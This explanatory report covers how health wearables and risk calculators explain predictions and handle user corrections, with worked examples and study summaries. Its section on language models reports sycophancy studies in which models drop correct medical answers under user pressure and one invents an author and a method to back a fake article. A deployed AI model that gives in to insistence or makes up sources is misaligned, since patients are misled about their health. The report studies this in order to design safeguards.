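Finding the reasons can take a lot of computing time. On a desktop computer, Das and colleagues needed about 6 seconds to explain one activity with LIME, 695 seconds with SHAP and 739 with Anchors. A watch has a slower processor and a small battery. It could leave the work to the phone, or score ten named events instead of hundreds of separate readings, which needs at most 1,024 runs of the model. The software has until the woman wakes up to find the reasons for the rhythm alert, but the cyclist may look at her log as soon as she gets off her bicycle.

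When a reason has passed these tests, the app can show the result along with its limits:

> Uneven beats between 3:10 and 3:14 affected the model's score most. With steady beats in those four minutes, the score would have been 0.45 instead of 0.80, and you would not have had an alert. This does not tell us why the beats were uneven, since a loose strap can produce the same pattern.

If a reason fails the check, the app should show "We could not find a clear reason for this result" and still offer the recording, the probability and the button for questioning the alert.

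### Simple models or tested performance

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has looked at these problems in the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with manufacturers on how to regulate AI medical devices. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports a March 2025 discussion among people from the health service, government, universities and industry. It records opinions rather than experiments and is not formal policy.

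Participants thought most patients want a meaningful explanation in ordinary language rather than technical detail. They warned that too much explanation can reduce confidence and too little can lead to blind trust, and they favoured screens that let people "drill down" for more detail. They were wary of the explanation methods SHAP and LIME because these rely on models that themselves need explaining, and the factors they find may not match clinical reasoning. Some saw value in checking whether several methods agree, but explanation methods, like models, can share the same error.

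The workshop report also lists objections from earlier MHRA work. One is that post hoc methods often add a layer of interpretation without making the model itself transparent. Another is that it is "a myth" that interpretable models must be less accurate, since simpler models may be just as effective and safer. The report gives no measurements to support this second objection, and its summary refers to an "ongoing tension between performance and explainability".

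UK medical device regulations do not cover explainability or interpretability, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), which recommends that the agency set out high-level expectations. The programme's next phase concentrated on other subjects, but the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) warns that users may check a device's output less carefully once they are used to it being right. If they also stop reading the reasons given for a prediction, those reasons will not protect them, even if they are faithful.

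The main argument for interpretable models is that people don't have to guess why the model made a prediction. When the model is a scoring table, the table shows the actual reasons for each prediction. These reasons take almost no computation to produce and are always the same for the same inputs. A doctor can also see if a row is unreasonable, whereas a post hoc explanation might leave that row out.

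But a model that people can follow doesn't automatically help them. Rago and colleagues describe an earlier study in which family doctors saw a chart of how QCancer weighted each factor, taken from the model's own formula. The chart did not increase the doctors' trust in the model or their use of it. Simple formulas also don't help if the manual doesn't explain them clearly, as with the insulin pumps.

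Those who put performance first argue that people already rely on judgements that nobody can fully explain. Woodcock and colleagues cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who holds that AI need not explain itself because humans can't explain their own neural processes either. A lay user can't judge whether uneven gaps are good evidence of a rhythm disorder. She may learn more from knowing that 80 of 100 alerts like hers were correct. If the scoring table finds 80 of every 100 irregular nights while a neural network finds 95, with equally few false alarms, choosing the table for its clearer reasons means missing 15 more of those nights.

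Performance figures are averages, though, and the woman wants to know about one night. She can't learn from a test on thousands of people whether her strap was loose between 03:10 and 03:14, and the test gives her and her doctor nothing specific to dispute. Good test results are a reason to use the network, but its explanation is still needed.

The maker can test the simple table and the network on the same recordings, including those from people with darker skin and from nights with a poor signal, to see how much accuracy the table would lose. If the table misses only one or two more episodes in 100 than the network, its clearer reasons may well justify using it. If it misses 15 more, the watch should use the network, with reasons that have passed the tests for faithfulness and stability. Mistakes in the activity log matter less, so the watch could use a rule such as "steady speed above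 15 kilometres an hour and few steps means cycling", even if it is sometimes wrong. The cyclist can easily understand that rule and see why it failed on the day she was stuck in traffic.

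## Asking what would change the prediction, and asking in conversation

A rule based on speed and steps would explain why the cyclist's watch logged a walk. She may also want to know why it didn't log a ride, or how to get tomorrow's ride logged correctly. Each question needs a different computation, so a system with only one kind of explanation will leave some of them unanswered.

### Six questions and how to compute the answers

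In the late 2000s, the computer scientists Brian Lim and Anind Dey studied what people ask about context-aware applications, which are programs that adapt to what their sensors detect about the user's situation. Six of the question types they identified suit a health monitor:

| Question | Example | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| What? | "What did my watch detect?" | Looks up the label, time and input data in the provenance record |
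| How sure? | "How likely is this to be right?" | Looks up the calibrated probability |
| Why? | "Why did I get this alert?" | Finds the inputs that mattered most and tests whether they really did |
| Why not? | "Why didn't it log a ride?" | Finds the inputs that put one label ahead of the other |
| What if? | "What if I weighed 5 kilos less?" | Changes that input and runs the model again |
| How do I change it? | "What would bring my risk below 20%?" | Searches for a change that gives the desired prediction |

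"Why" and "why not" can have different answers. For the bicycle ride, the model gave 0.5 to walking and 0.4 to cycling. Suppose the regular movement of the cyclist's wrist raised both scores equally. This movement helps to explain why walking scored 0.5, but not why it scored higher than cycling. To answer "why not cycling", the software has to explain the 0.1 difference.

Some "what if" questions can't be answered by changing an input and running the model again. If the woman asks what the watch would have predicted with a tighter strap, it can't re-record the night. It can only check the existing recording for signs of a loose strap, and it should tell her about this limit.

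### Searching for the smallest change

To answer "How do I change it?", the software looks for a counterfactual, here a changed set of inputs that would give the prediction the user wants. There are usually many, so it looks for the one closest to her present situation:

*find the x′ with the smallest d(x, x′) such that f(x′) < t and x′ is possible*

Here *x* is the user's current data, *x′* is the changed data, *f* is the model and *t* is the target that the prediction has to fall below. The distance *d* measures how much has changed. Kilograms and minutes are not comparable, so developers can divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people, *sᵢ*, and add up the results:

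*d(x, x′) = Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / sᵢ*

Take an invented model that gives a 55-year-old woman who weighs 90 kilograms a 30% risk of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years. She asks what would bring it below 20%. The model works in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that she gets diabetes divided by the chance that she doesn't. A risk of 30% is a log-odds of −0.85 and 20% is −1.39, so the total has to fall by about 0.54. Each year of age adds 0.09, each kilogram adds 0.06 and each weekly minute of exercise subtracts 0.002. If the typical variation is 10 years, 10 kilograms and 100 minutes, these changes would all reach the target:

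| Change | Fall in log-odds | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years younger | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| 9 kilograms lighter | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| 5 kilograms lighter and 120 more minutes of exercise a week | 0.30 + 0.24 = 0.54 | 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 |
| 270 more minutes of exercise a week | 0.54 | 2.7 |

Without constraints, the search would return a six-year reduction in her age. Developers therefore lock inputs that nobody can change, such as age and family history, and the search then returns a weight loss of 9 kilograms. If clinicians also limit weight loss to 5 kilograms, it returns the combination of weight loss and exercise. The app could show several results, because someone with a bad knee may find 120 minutes of exercise harder than the distance measure indicates.

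A counterfactual shows only how the model's prediction would change. The model learned from people who weighed different amounts and may have differed in other ways too, so a lower predicted risk at 81 kilograms doesn't prove that losing 9 kilograms would reduce the woman's real risk by the same amount. Clinicians need other evidence before the app presents the change as advice.

For the rhythm alert, this kind of search could be harmful. The smallest change that brings the score below 0.70 might be ten fewer minutes of clear signal, which she could get by loosening the strap. That would stop the alert without changing her heart rhythm. Designers should offer "How do I change it?" only where a different prediction would reflect a real benefit to the user.

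### Recommendations that people with diabetes could use

In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, Bhattacharya and Stiglic (2023) tested a dashboard that let people change a patient's values and recommended ways to lower the risk. They call such explanations directive because they guide the user towards an action. The dashboard's model was a logistic regression, like the one in the example above, and was trained on records from five Slovenian primary care institutions.

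The recommendations came from a counterfactual tool called DiCE. The researchers allowed it to change only factors that patients can control, such as physical activity, and used limits from the data to rule out absurd values. The dashboard turned the results into sentences, such as advice to exercise for 30 minutes a day, and labelled each one easy or difficult. A change of up to 10% in a measurement counted as easy. This rule is crude, since losing 9 kilograms would count as easy for someone who weighs 90.

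After 11 health professionals reviewed an early version of the dashboard, 45 health professionals and 51 people with diabetes used an improved version online. One task was to suggest how a patient shown on the dashboard could reduce a high risk. All the professionals answered correctly, as did 45 of the 51 people with diabetes, but 22 of those 45 people with diabetes could not fully justify their answer. People over 50 had particular trouble with this.

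About 69% of the people with diabetes used the counterfactual recommendations for the task. Some took quick suggestions from the list, then checked charts of the patient's measurements to see why the suggestions would help. Health professionals who saw the early version had found the recommendations too general. One thought patients would trust the recommendations more if they were less generic.

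Of the people with diabetes, 48 were positive about using the dashboard, and most of them mentioned that seeing the risk change as they altered the values increased their motivation. But they saw other people's data, and everyone used the same dashboard, so the study can't show whether the explanations worked better than a plain risk figure or led anyone to change their habits.

### When a slider creates an impossible person

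*Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm, October 2026) reported a small study in which lay people explored a diabetes model themselves. The researchers recruited 15 people through personal contacts. Their average age was 28, and most had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

Participants saw sample data and imagined that it was their own. The screen showed an estimated risk next to the population average, a chart of the factors behind the estimate and figures on the model's accuracy. They explored this display for five to eight minutes, then spent another five to eight minutes changing age, weight and smoking status. After each part, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered questions about what they had seen. The researchers scored the answers.

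The researchers compared these scores with the self-ratings for nine participants. Six understood the main display better than they had thought, and eight did so for the adjustable inputs. One participant did much worse on both than they had expected. The group was too small for significance tests, and a self-rating of 3 may not mean the same as a researcher's score of 3. Some questions were easy, such as whether the patient's risk was higher or lower than average. People with less technical training might do worse.

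Several participants were unsure whether the percentage was the chance of having diabetes now or of getting it later, and one asked whether it covered the next ten years or a lifetime. Another did not recognise "T2D", the screen's abbreviation for type 2 diabetes. Without a time span, the answer to a "what if" question is also hard to use, because a fall from 30% to 20% in ten-year risk is not the same as that fall in lifetime risk.

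The weight control had a less obvious fault. When participants changed the weight, cholesterol stayed the same, although the two are often linked. The new combination could therefore be unlike anyone in the training data, which would make the model's output unreliable. One participant saw the risk go up as the weight went down. Another noticed that smoking made no difference and became less confident in the tool.

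Ngai and colleagues found that trust fell when results conflicted with what people already believed, and they recommend explaining results that seem wrong. But these participants had good reason to be suspicious, since the model may have been applied outside the range of its data.

The researchers also recommend changing linked values together. They suggest letting users adjust their diet or exercise rather than a single measurement, which would suit the participants who wanted practical advice. An app could estimate how cholesterol usually differs between people who weigh 90 and 81 kilograms, and adjust the cholesterol value as the user moves the weight slider. If the result didn't resemble anyone in the training data, the app should show "We can't estimate this combination" instead of a percentage. Developers need the same check in a counterfactual search, because the model's errors on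 unusual combinations of values can make a small change look far more effective than it is.

### Questions about things the model does not use

Users also ask about facts the model never received. *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) examines a public website that estimates the chance of a live birth over six cycles of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Its model was trained on the records of 113,873 women treated in the UK between 1999 and 2008. The researchers analysed user feedback from 2020 to 2024, then surveyed 11 people with experience of IVF and interviewed four participants.

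Apart from display problems, the most common theme was why the model ignored something the user considered important. One user had severe endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The website did not ask about it, so this user assumed the true chance of success was lower than the one shown. The developers had data on endometriosis but left it out because it did not significantly predict live births. The website didn't explain this. Another user objected to being asked how long she had been trying to conceive, which was irrelevant because she was in a lesbian relationship and had gone straight to IVF.

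Attribution and "what if" tools can't answer questions about a health condition that isn't among the model's inputs, because they can only score or change the inputs it has. If the app gives no answer, the user may wrongly assume that the model took her condition into account, or that the prediction is worthless without it.

Sivaprasad and colleagues propose four categories for answering these questions. A watch could use them as follows, with invented examples:

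| Why the model does not use the fact | What the watch could show |
|---|---|
| The developers tested it and it made no difference | "We tested whether your height improves this result. It did not." |
| Earlier research found that it was unimportant | "Earlier studies found that being left-handed does not affect this result." |
| It matters, but the training data included too few cases | "Few people in our recordings had a pacemaker. This result may be wrong for you." |
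| The developers did not consider it | "The model has no information about this medicine. Ask your doctor whether it can affect your heart rhythm." |

The maker has to prepare these answers in advance because the model contains no record of what its developers left out. No list will cover every question, so the default answer should be that the model does not use the fact the user asked about and that nobody has checked whether it matters.

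People may also need help asking questions. None of the 11 survey participants asked in their own words how the model reached its prediction, but six chose that question from a list. Only one mentioned the model's accuracy, although eight chose questions from the list about its performance or data. A watch could therefore suggest a few questions and also let users type their own.

The survey participants also rated their understanding slightly higher than they scored when tested, at 0.86 against 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ngai and colleagues found the opposite. Both groups were tiny, but the mismatch is another reason to test understanding directly.

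### Putting a language model between the user and the prediction

Typed questions rarely match a prepared list word for word. A language model can recognise that "Is my heart about to stop?" is a question about what the alert means, and can put the answer in ordinary words. But it did not make the prediction. It has no access to the score, the recording or the reasons unless the software supplies them. A safe exchange about the rhythm alert could go through these steps:

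1. The language model works out which type of question the woman has asked.
2. Other software looks up the answer or computes it. For a "what if" question, it runs Night Rhythm again with the changed input.
3. The language model receives the result along with the provenance record, the calibrated probability, the reasons that passed the faithfulness tests and the list of facts that Night Rhythm does not use.
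4. It writes an answer from this material alone.
5. A separate check compares the numbers and reasons in the answer with that material, and blocks any that are not in it.

The last step matters because a language model produces text that is likely to follow the question, whether or not it is true in this case. Many articles about irregular heart rhythms mention alcohol, so if the woman asks why she got the alert, the model might write "Drinking alcohol last night may have caused this", although the watch has no information about what she drank.

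*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a user's message cited a made-up medical article to support a false claim. In its written reasoning, the language model failed to identify the article as fake and invented an author and a study method that seemed to support the claim.

A fluent conversation may make such inventions harder to notice. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) cites earlier research in which a conversational interface improved people's understanding of an AI system but also led them to rely on it too much. In the paper's own experiment, 140 older adults judged storyboards in which a voice assistant explained a routine reminder or an emergency alert. Participants preferred an assistant with an agreeable manner. In emergencies, explanations based on current information from the home did especially well compared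 with those based on earlier conversations. The experiment measured how people perceived the explanations, so it doesn't show that an agreeable manner helps them judge an alert. Ping and colleagues cite research suggesting that training a model to be warm or agreeable can make it more likely to go along with false beliefs.

### How often language models change a correct answer

Researchers call a language model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong sycophancy. In health monitoring, a worried user may argue with a correct alert, and the model may then agree that nothing is wrong.

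Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, measured the effect on 1,273 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. Most of the researchers worked at the AI company Dynamo AI. After each model had answered, they sent one follow-up message and recorded its new answer. These are the results for two of the five models, averaged over several wordings of each kind of message:

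| Follow-up message | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% correct | 92.5% correct |
| A neutral request to think again | 84.6% | 92.0% |
| A claim that other people or sources favour a wrong answer | 48.6% | 89.5% |
| Background information that makes the right answer look doubtful | 45.6% | 61.7% |

GPT-4.1 was fairly resistant to being told a wrong answer, but misleading background information affected it badly. A health app that looks up articles to answer questions could accidentally supply such information, for instance by retrieving a page about harmless causes of an irregular pulse. Both models date from spring 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

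Ping and colleagues tested five models that anyone can download, using 500 questions from a collection of health information for the public. When a model answered correctly, the researchers objected with a false claim. The models switched to the false claim in 6.99% of these cases, and the rates for individual models ranged from 0.41% to 14.12%. The overall rate was 5.05% when the user claimed to be a layperson and 9.01% when the user claimed to be a physician.

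Giving the models the verified answer in their instructions reduced the rate only from 7.80% to 6.30%, so a language model in a health monitor may not keep to the correct record even when it has been supplied. Overall, false claims without any evidence also worked better than those backed by invented guidelines, at 8.69% against 5.67%. The researchers suggest that the models examined a claim more closely when it came with a source to check. A user who offers evidence should be more likely to change the answer than one who just insists, but these results suggest the opposite may be true.

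The most recent measurement, from October 2026, used longer arguments. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 medical cases and had another model play a patient who believed a wrong diagnosis. The patient repeated this belief over three turns without adding symptoms or test results. On average, the patient's belief became the model's leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one. In these close cases, the rates were 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of two widely used chat assistants.

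Even when the simulated patient expressed only mild doubt, without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations. Some of the first diagnoses were wrong, so not every change was a mistake, and accuracy is a better measure of the harm. On exam-style cases, accuracy fell by 11.3 to 31.9 percentage points when the patient argued for a close but wrong diagnosis, and by about 12 points for each of the two chat assistants.

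The models also rated nearly all their leading diagnoses 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. So if the woman asks how certain the prediction is, her watch should show Night Rhythm's calibrated probability rather than the language model's estimate.

The three studies measured different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. All of them used scripted or simulated users, and none tested a language model explaining another model's prediction. They are still good evidence of a risk, and makers have to test for it in their own systems because the rate depends heavily on the model and on how the user objects.

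### New evidence may change the answer, insistence may not

A health monitor should change its answer when the user supplies relevant new evidence, but not when she only repeats her objection. Instructing the language model to behave this way is not enough. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 conversations in which patients pressed for unsafe advice. Instructions not to give in reduced unsafe agreement in several models but did not eliminate it.

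A stronger safeguard is to keep the prediction out of the language model's control, so that only Night Rhythm can produce a new score. When the woman objects to the alert, the software has three cases to deal with:

- She supplies a fact that Night Rhythm uses. If she wore the watch on her right wrist but the setting says left, the software corrects the setting, runs the model again and shows both results.
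- She supplies a fact that Night Rhythm does not use, such as a new medicine. The score stays the same, but the software saves the fact with the alert and tells her that the result does not take it into account.
- She supplies no new fact. The score and the medical advice stay the same, and the language model can explain them in another way or offer to help her take the recording to a doctor.

If she writes for the third time that her heart is fine, the watch could reply:

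> I understand that you feel well. The result is still an 80% chance of an irregular rhythm last night, because I have no new information about that night. An irregular rhythm often causes no symptoms. You can save the recording and ask your doctor to check it.

Even when the score is fixed, the wording around it can change. The language model could repeat the 80% and then add that she probably has nothing to worry about. The maker therefore has to test whole conversations, for example by sending the same objection five times and checking that the model still advises contacting a doctor.

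The tests also need cases in which the answer should change. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a distinction from SycEval, an earlier test, between regressive changes, from a correct answer to an incorrect one, and progressive changes, from an incorrect answer to a correct one. A system that ignored every objection would make no regressive changes, but it would also keep every mistake. The maker should count both kinds of change, using some objections that contain real evidence and some that contain none.

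When the cyclist first tells her watch that she was on her bicycle, her objection counts as evidence even without proof, but repeating it twice adds no more.

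## Overwriting a prediction and what the change affects

When the cyclist tells her watch that she rode to work, more than the word "walk" on the screen may need to change. The watch has also stored a record of the trip. It may have used that record, for instance to count the trip towards a weekly walking goal, and it may use her correction to retrain its model. Some of these effects are easy to undo and others are impossible, so designers have to decide about each one separately.

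### Four things an override can change

An override can change the label, the stored record, the action that follows from the prediction, and the model itself. These defaults would suit the invented watch:

| What changes | What happens by default | Who else sees or feels it | How the user undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the screen | "Walk" becomes "ride" at once | Anyone who can see her log | She taps "Undo" |
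| Stored record | The watch saves the correction beside the original and recalculates the totals | Her doctor or the maker's support staff, if she shares the record | She withdraws the correction, which restores the old totals |
| Action, such as an alarm or a dose | The change applies this once | A relative or nurse who gets the same alarm | She can turn an alarm back on, but can't take back insulin |
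| Model | Nothing changes until she agrees | Nobody, if only her personal model learns; every user, if the general model does | She returns to the saved version, and the maker removes her correction from the training examples |

Overriding an alert should have a narrow effect. If a woman dismisses a heart rhythm alert on her watch, the watch should stop showing it but still check her rhythm the next night and alert her again if necessary. Turning off all future alerts is a bigger decision, so that option belongs in the settings, next to a sentence about what she would miss. Other people may also depend on the alert. If a daughter receives alerts about her father's heart and he dismisses one, her phone should keep the alert and add "Your father marked this alert as wrong at 7:40".

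The watch should let users choose separately whether a correction also updates the model, because someone who fixes one ride may only want to correct that record. After saving the correction, it could display the prompt "Use this to recognise your rides in future?"

### Why the original prediction stays in the record

If corrections replaced predictions in the log, nobody could later find out whether the model or the user had been right. A doctor might see a night marked "regular" without learning that the model had scored it 0.80 and that the woman had changed the label because she felt well. The maker would also lose evidence of the model's errors, because every corrected prediction would look as if it had been right from the start.

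In *Self-Management Behaviors in Adults on Insulin Pump Therapy*, Groat, Grando and colleagues (2017) could count how often people departed from their insulin pump's advice because the pumps had stored both the suggested dose and the dose the user chose. But they did not collect people's reasons, so they couldn't tell a sensible adjustment from a mistake. A watch could ask for a reason with each correction, offer a few choices such as "I remember what I did" or "My strap was loose", and let the user skip the question.

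### How much a correction should count

The user's report is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a way to combine it with the model's estimate. Take a different ride, for which the watch gives walking 70%, cycling 20% and anything else 10%. The user reports that she was cycling. Suppose that people make this report 90% of the time when they were cycling and 5% of the time when they were not, perhaps because they edited the wrong trip. All these figures are illustrative. The rule multiplies each estimate by the chance of the report, then divides by the total:

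*P(activity given report) = P(activity) × P(report given activity) / total over all activities*

| Activity | Watch's estimate | Chance of the report "cycling" | Product | Estimate after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 70% | 5% | 0.035 | 16% |
| Cycling | 20% | 90% | 0.180 | 82% |
| Anything else | 10% | 5% | 0.005 | 2% |

The products add up to 0.220, and 0.180 / 0.220 is about 82%, so her report has made a previously unlikely answer the most likely one.

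Her log should still show "ride", not "82% ride". The 82% is more useful when the maker decides whether to train a model on her correction, because about 18 in every 100 corrections like this one would be wrong. If location data show a steady speed that is 30 times as likely when she is cycling as when she is not, and this evidence is independent of her report, the chance that she was cycling rises from 82% to above 99%.

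The timing of a correction also affects how much it changes the prediction. A week later, a user might have trouble remembering which days she cycled. If people then report a ride on only 70% of the days they cycled, and on 10% of the days they didn't, the same correction raises the probability that she cycled from 20% to 64%.

### Why "I feel fine" counts for little

For the rhythm alert, the model starts at an 80% chance of an irregular rhythm. The woman reports that she feels fine. Suppose that many night-time episodes are silent, so 90% of people who had one would say this in the morning, along with 95% of people who had none. These figures are also invented. The calculation is:

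*0.80 × 0.90 / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.72 / 0.91 ≈ 79%*

Her report lowers the chance by about one percentage point. Even if half of all people with an episode noticed something, the chance would fall only to about 68%.

"I was cycling" is stronger evidence about a user's activity than "I feel fine" is about her heart rhythm. People say "I was cycling" 18 times as often when it is true as when it is not, but they say "I feel fine" almost as often with an irregular rhythm as without one. The system should therefore weight an override by what the user can know, rather than by how sure she sounds.

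With the figures above, if the user reported feeling something unusual in the night, the chance of an irregular rhythm would rise from 80% to about 89%, so symptoms deserve more weight than their absence. She may also know that her strap was loose, which is a good reason to check the signal again but isn't evidence of what her heart was doing.

Sleep trackers should similarly separate the labels users can replace from those they can only comment on. Someone who lay awake for an hour can correct an "asleep" label, though she may be wrong about the exact minutes. She cannot know whether she was in deep or light sleep at two in the morning, so the app should let her add a note to that label but not replace it.

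### Teaching a model from a few examples

Bayes' rule is used to work out what happened on one ride. A model that learns from a user's correction also applies it to later rides. This helps if the correction is right, but repeats the mistake if it is wrong.

Le, Choube and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-loop Incremental Learning for Human Activity Recognition with Multimodal Wearable Sensors*, designed a system that learns new activities from a short sample and a few answers. It has a separate yes-or-no classifier for each activity, so it can recognise two at once, such as standing and chopping food. To add "lying down", it would work like this:

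1. The user names the activity and does it for 30 to 60 seconds.
2. The system runs its existing classifiers on the new recording. Suppose the one for "sitting" responds.
3. It asks whether she was also sitting.
4. If she says no, it retrains the "sitting" classifier, using the recording as an example of what sitting is not. If she says yes, the classifier was right and stays as it is.
5. It trains a new classifier for "lying down".

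Training on new examples can make a model worse at what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The system limits this by retraining only the classifiers that made a mistake and mixing old examples in with the new ones. It never changes the shared part of the network, which turns sensor readings into features.

The researchers tested the method on four existing sets of recordings. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses an activity or reports one that did not happen. These are the averages across all activities for one of the two versions they built:

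| Recordings | Old classifiers left alone | Old classifiers updated from answers | Everything retrained each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities in a laboratory | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Everyday life | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Household actions, such as opening a fridge | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Outdoor workouts | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Retraining everything was usually more accurate than the targeted method but took far more work. For the everyday recordings, it required about 250 updates to existing classifiers per person, compared with 11 for the targeted method.

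Recognition improved most for activities that the system already covered. In the workout recordings, the score for jogging, lunges and sit-ups rose from 0.19 to 0.88, while the score for newly added activities stayed at 0.81. Many of the new activities were variations on existing ones, such as jogging with sidesteps, and the answers taught the old classifiers to exclude them. A watch that learned from the cyclist could likewise get better at recognizing walking as well as cycling.

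Le and colleagues tried two other kinds of advice, about which sensors matter for an activity and which activities can't happen together. Neither made much difference overall, and both made some results worse. Marking the relevant sensors improved recognition of flossing by 0.10 but worsened recognition of treadmill walking by 0.14. Researchers simulated all the answers in these tests, so even a specialist's idea of which sensors matter was often unhelpful. A watch should ask the cyclist what she was doing, which she knows, and leave the choice of sensors to the software.

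The simulation is also the study's main weakness. The researchers expect real users to give noisier and less consistent answers, and they could not test how well the system would work as people's habits changed over months.

### What people's own labels are worth

*A Context-Assisted, Semi-Automated Activity Recall Interface Allowing Uncertainty* (2025) reports two studies in which students labelled their own daily activities. A phone screen showed their location, steps, heart rate and other clues beside a timeline. They could mark part of an activity as uncertain, for example if they weren't sure when it had ended.

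In the first study, 11 students labelled the same day with three versions of the screen. When they created every label themselves, they marked 44.1% of the labelled time as uncertain. When the system suggested labels they could accept or change, this fell to 7.6%. The suggestions also made labelling faster, and all 11 students found them helpful.

The suggestions may have helped people remember, but may also have made them sure of things they didn't remember. One student reported being more confident about what had happened after seeing the suggestions. The researchers treat the drop as a possible bias, and the comparison does not show whether the extra confidence was justified.

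A confirmation should count for less when users often accept wrong suggestions. Suppose a watch suggests "walk" with 70% probability, and users who were walking accept the suggestion 95% of the time. If users who weren't walking mistakenly accept it 5% of the time, a tap on "Yes" raises the probability of walking to 98%. If they accept it 30% of the time because it is already filled in, the same tap raises the probability to 88%. These figures are invented, but a maker could measure the real ones by occasionally asking "What were you doing?" without a suggestion.

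Honest labels can still be imprecise. In the second study, 14 students used the screen in daily life, and the researchers compared their labels with predictions from a sensor on the thigh. The labels agreed with these predictions better (overall F1 score 0.84) than labels from a telephone interview (0.68) or a website (0.78), but the score for walking and running was only 0.45. One reason was that people labelled in blocks of five minutes, so a walk from 16:35 to 16:43 was recorded as lasting until 16:45. One student labelled two hours of cricket as standing and walking throughout. Timing errors matter for training. In earlier research that the paper cites, shifting the boundaries of activities by 5% noticeably reduced a model's accuracy.

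### Letting a language model check the labels

Software can look for these errors. Le, Choube and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of using a multi-agent LLM system to correct annotations*, gave the students' labels and sensor data to a multi-agent system, which divides the work among several language-model programs. The researchers had first corrected the labels by hand wherever the data clearly contradicted them. For instance, if a student had marked a bus ride as ending at 11:00 but the location data showed that it ended at 10:55, they treated the last five minutes as wrong. They also split up labels that merged several activities and looked for activities that students had left out.

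The system improved the F1 score of the students' labels by up to 9.9%. In a second task, it rebuilt timelines of whole days from sensor data and brief reports, such as a list of activities. These timelines matched human labels with F1 scores of 75% to 92%.

No cameras recorded what the students actually did. The researchers based their corrected labels largely on the same kinds of data the system used, so a high score means the system's judgements were similar to theirs. The system was also meant to help researchers clean up a dataset, where one wrong change matters less than in a person's own health record.

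On a watch, a language model should therefore point out the conflict and let the user decide. It could display, "You marked a bus ride until 11:00, but you seem to have stopped moving at 10:55. Change the end time?" If it changed the entry without asking, it would override the user's correction, and she might never find out.

### How many questions people will answer

Asking people for labels takes up their time and interrupts them. During the week in which the 14 students used the labelling screen without other tasks, they spent a median of 10.8 minutes a day on it, and this did not change noticeably over the week. Their watches also prompted them every 10 minutes to report what they were doing. They answered 68.4% of these prompts, which would be about 60 out of 90 over a 15-hour waking day.

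That is a surprisingly high response, but the students were paid and knew the study would end. Someone who bought a watch to check her heart has no such reason to answer 60 questions a day. People also miss prompts during exercise or a conversation, and the cyclist can't safely tap her watch in traffic. The answers may therefore leave out the activities that the model most needs to learn.

For an ordinary watch, it is more realistic to show one question after a doubtful trip, plus an occasional random check of the model's calibration. If the user ignores several questions in a row, the watch should show them less often.

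### When a correction harms other users

A wrong correction to a personal model affects only the person who made it. If the maker retrains the general model on users' corrections, wrong corrections from one group can make its predictions worse for people who have never corrected one.

This could happen with the rhythm alert even if no one is careless. Suppose 80 of 100 alerts are correct. By the earlier figures, 72 of the 80 people with an irregular rhythm feel fine, as do 19 of the other 20. If all 91 press "not irregular" and the maker treats this as the right answer, 72 of the 91 new labels are wrong. A model trained on them would learn to miss silent episodes. A watch is most useful for these episodes because the wearer has no other warning.

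Averaging over more users would not solve this, because they would all make the same mistake for the same reason. The maker should store "I feel fine" as a report about symptoms and train the model on the electrical recordings that it already needs for calibration.

Activity corrections are safer to learn from, but they also vary between people. One person may log a ride on an electric bicycle as cycling and another as transport. Some users correct every trip while most correct none, so the maker has to keep a few frequent correctors from determining what the model counts as cycling for everyone. Before releasing a retrained model, the maker should test it on recordings with confirmed labels, including activities that nobody has corrected recently and people from groups that make few corrections. If the new version does worse for any of these activities or groups, the maker can keep the old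 one.

### When the override is a dose of insulin

A wrong insulin dose needs correcting sooner than a wrong activity label, because too little insulin leaves glucose high and too much can push it dangerously low within hours. Users of bolus calculators still have to be able to override the suggested dose, because they may have information the calculator lacks, such as a plan to go cycling after lunch.

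Groat and colleagues analysed about a month of pump data from each of 19 adults with type 1 diabetes. When these adults consulted the dose calculator, on average they took the dose it suggested 85.7% of the time, a larger one 7.4% of the time and a smaller one 6.9%. They gave 13.0% of their doses without consulting it.

People's habits varied widely around these averages. Eight people followed the calculator more than 90% of the time, while one chose a different dose about half the time. Two others gave roughly half their doses without asking for a suggestion. These people had used pumps for 11 years on average, so some may have had good reasons, but the pump data could not show whether they did. The researchers also did not compare glucose after accepted doses with glucose after changed ones, so the study does not show whether people were better off for overriding the pump.

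### A calculator that learns from the dose taken

An ordinary bolus calculator keeps the same settings until someone changes them. PEPPER, a research system for people with type 1 diabetes, adjusted its settings by using case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding a similar one from the past. Avari, Leal and colleagues, in *Safety and feasibility of the PEPPER adaptive bolus advisor and safety system*, tested it in a randomised trial. For each meal, the system went through these steps:

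1. The user entered the carbohydrate in the meal and could add other details, such as alcohol, stress or planned exercise.
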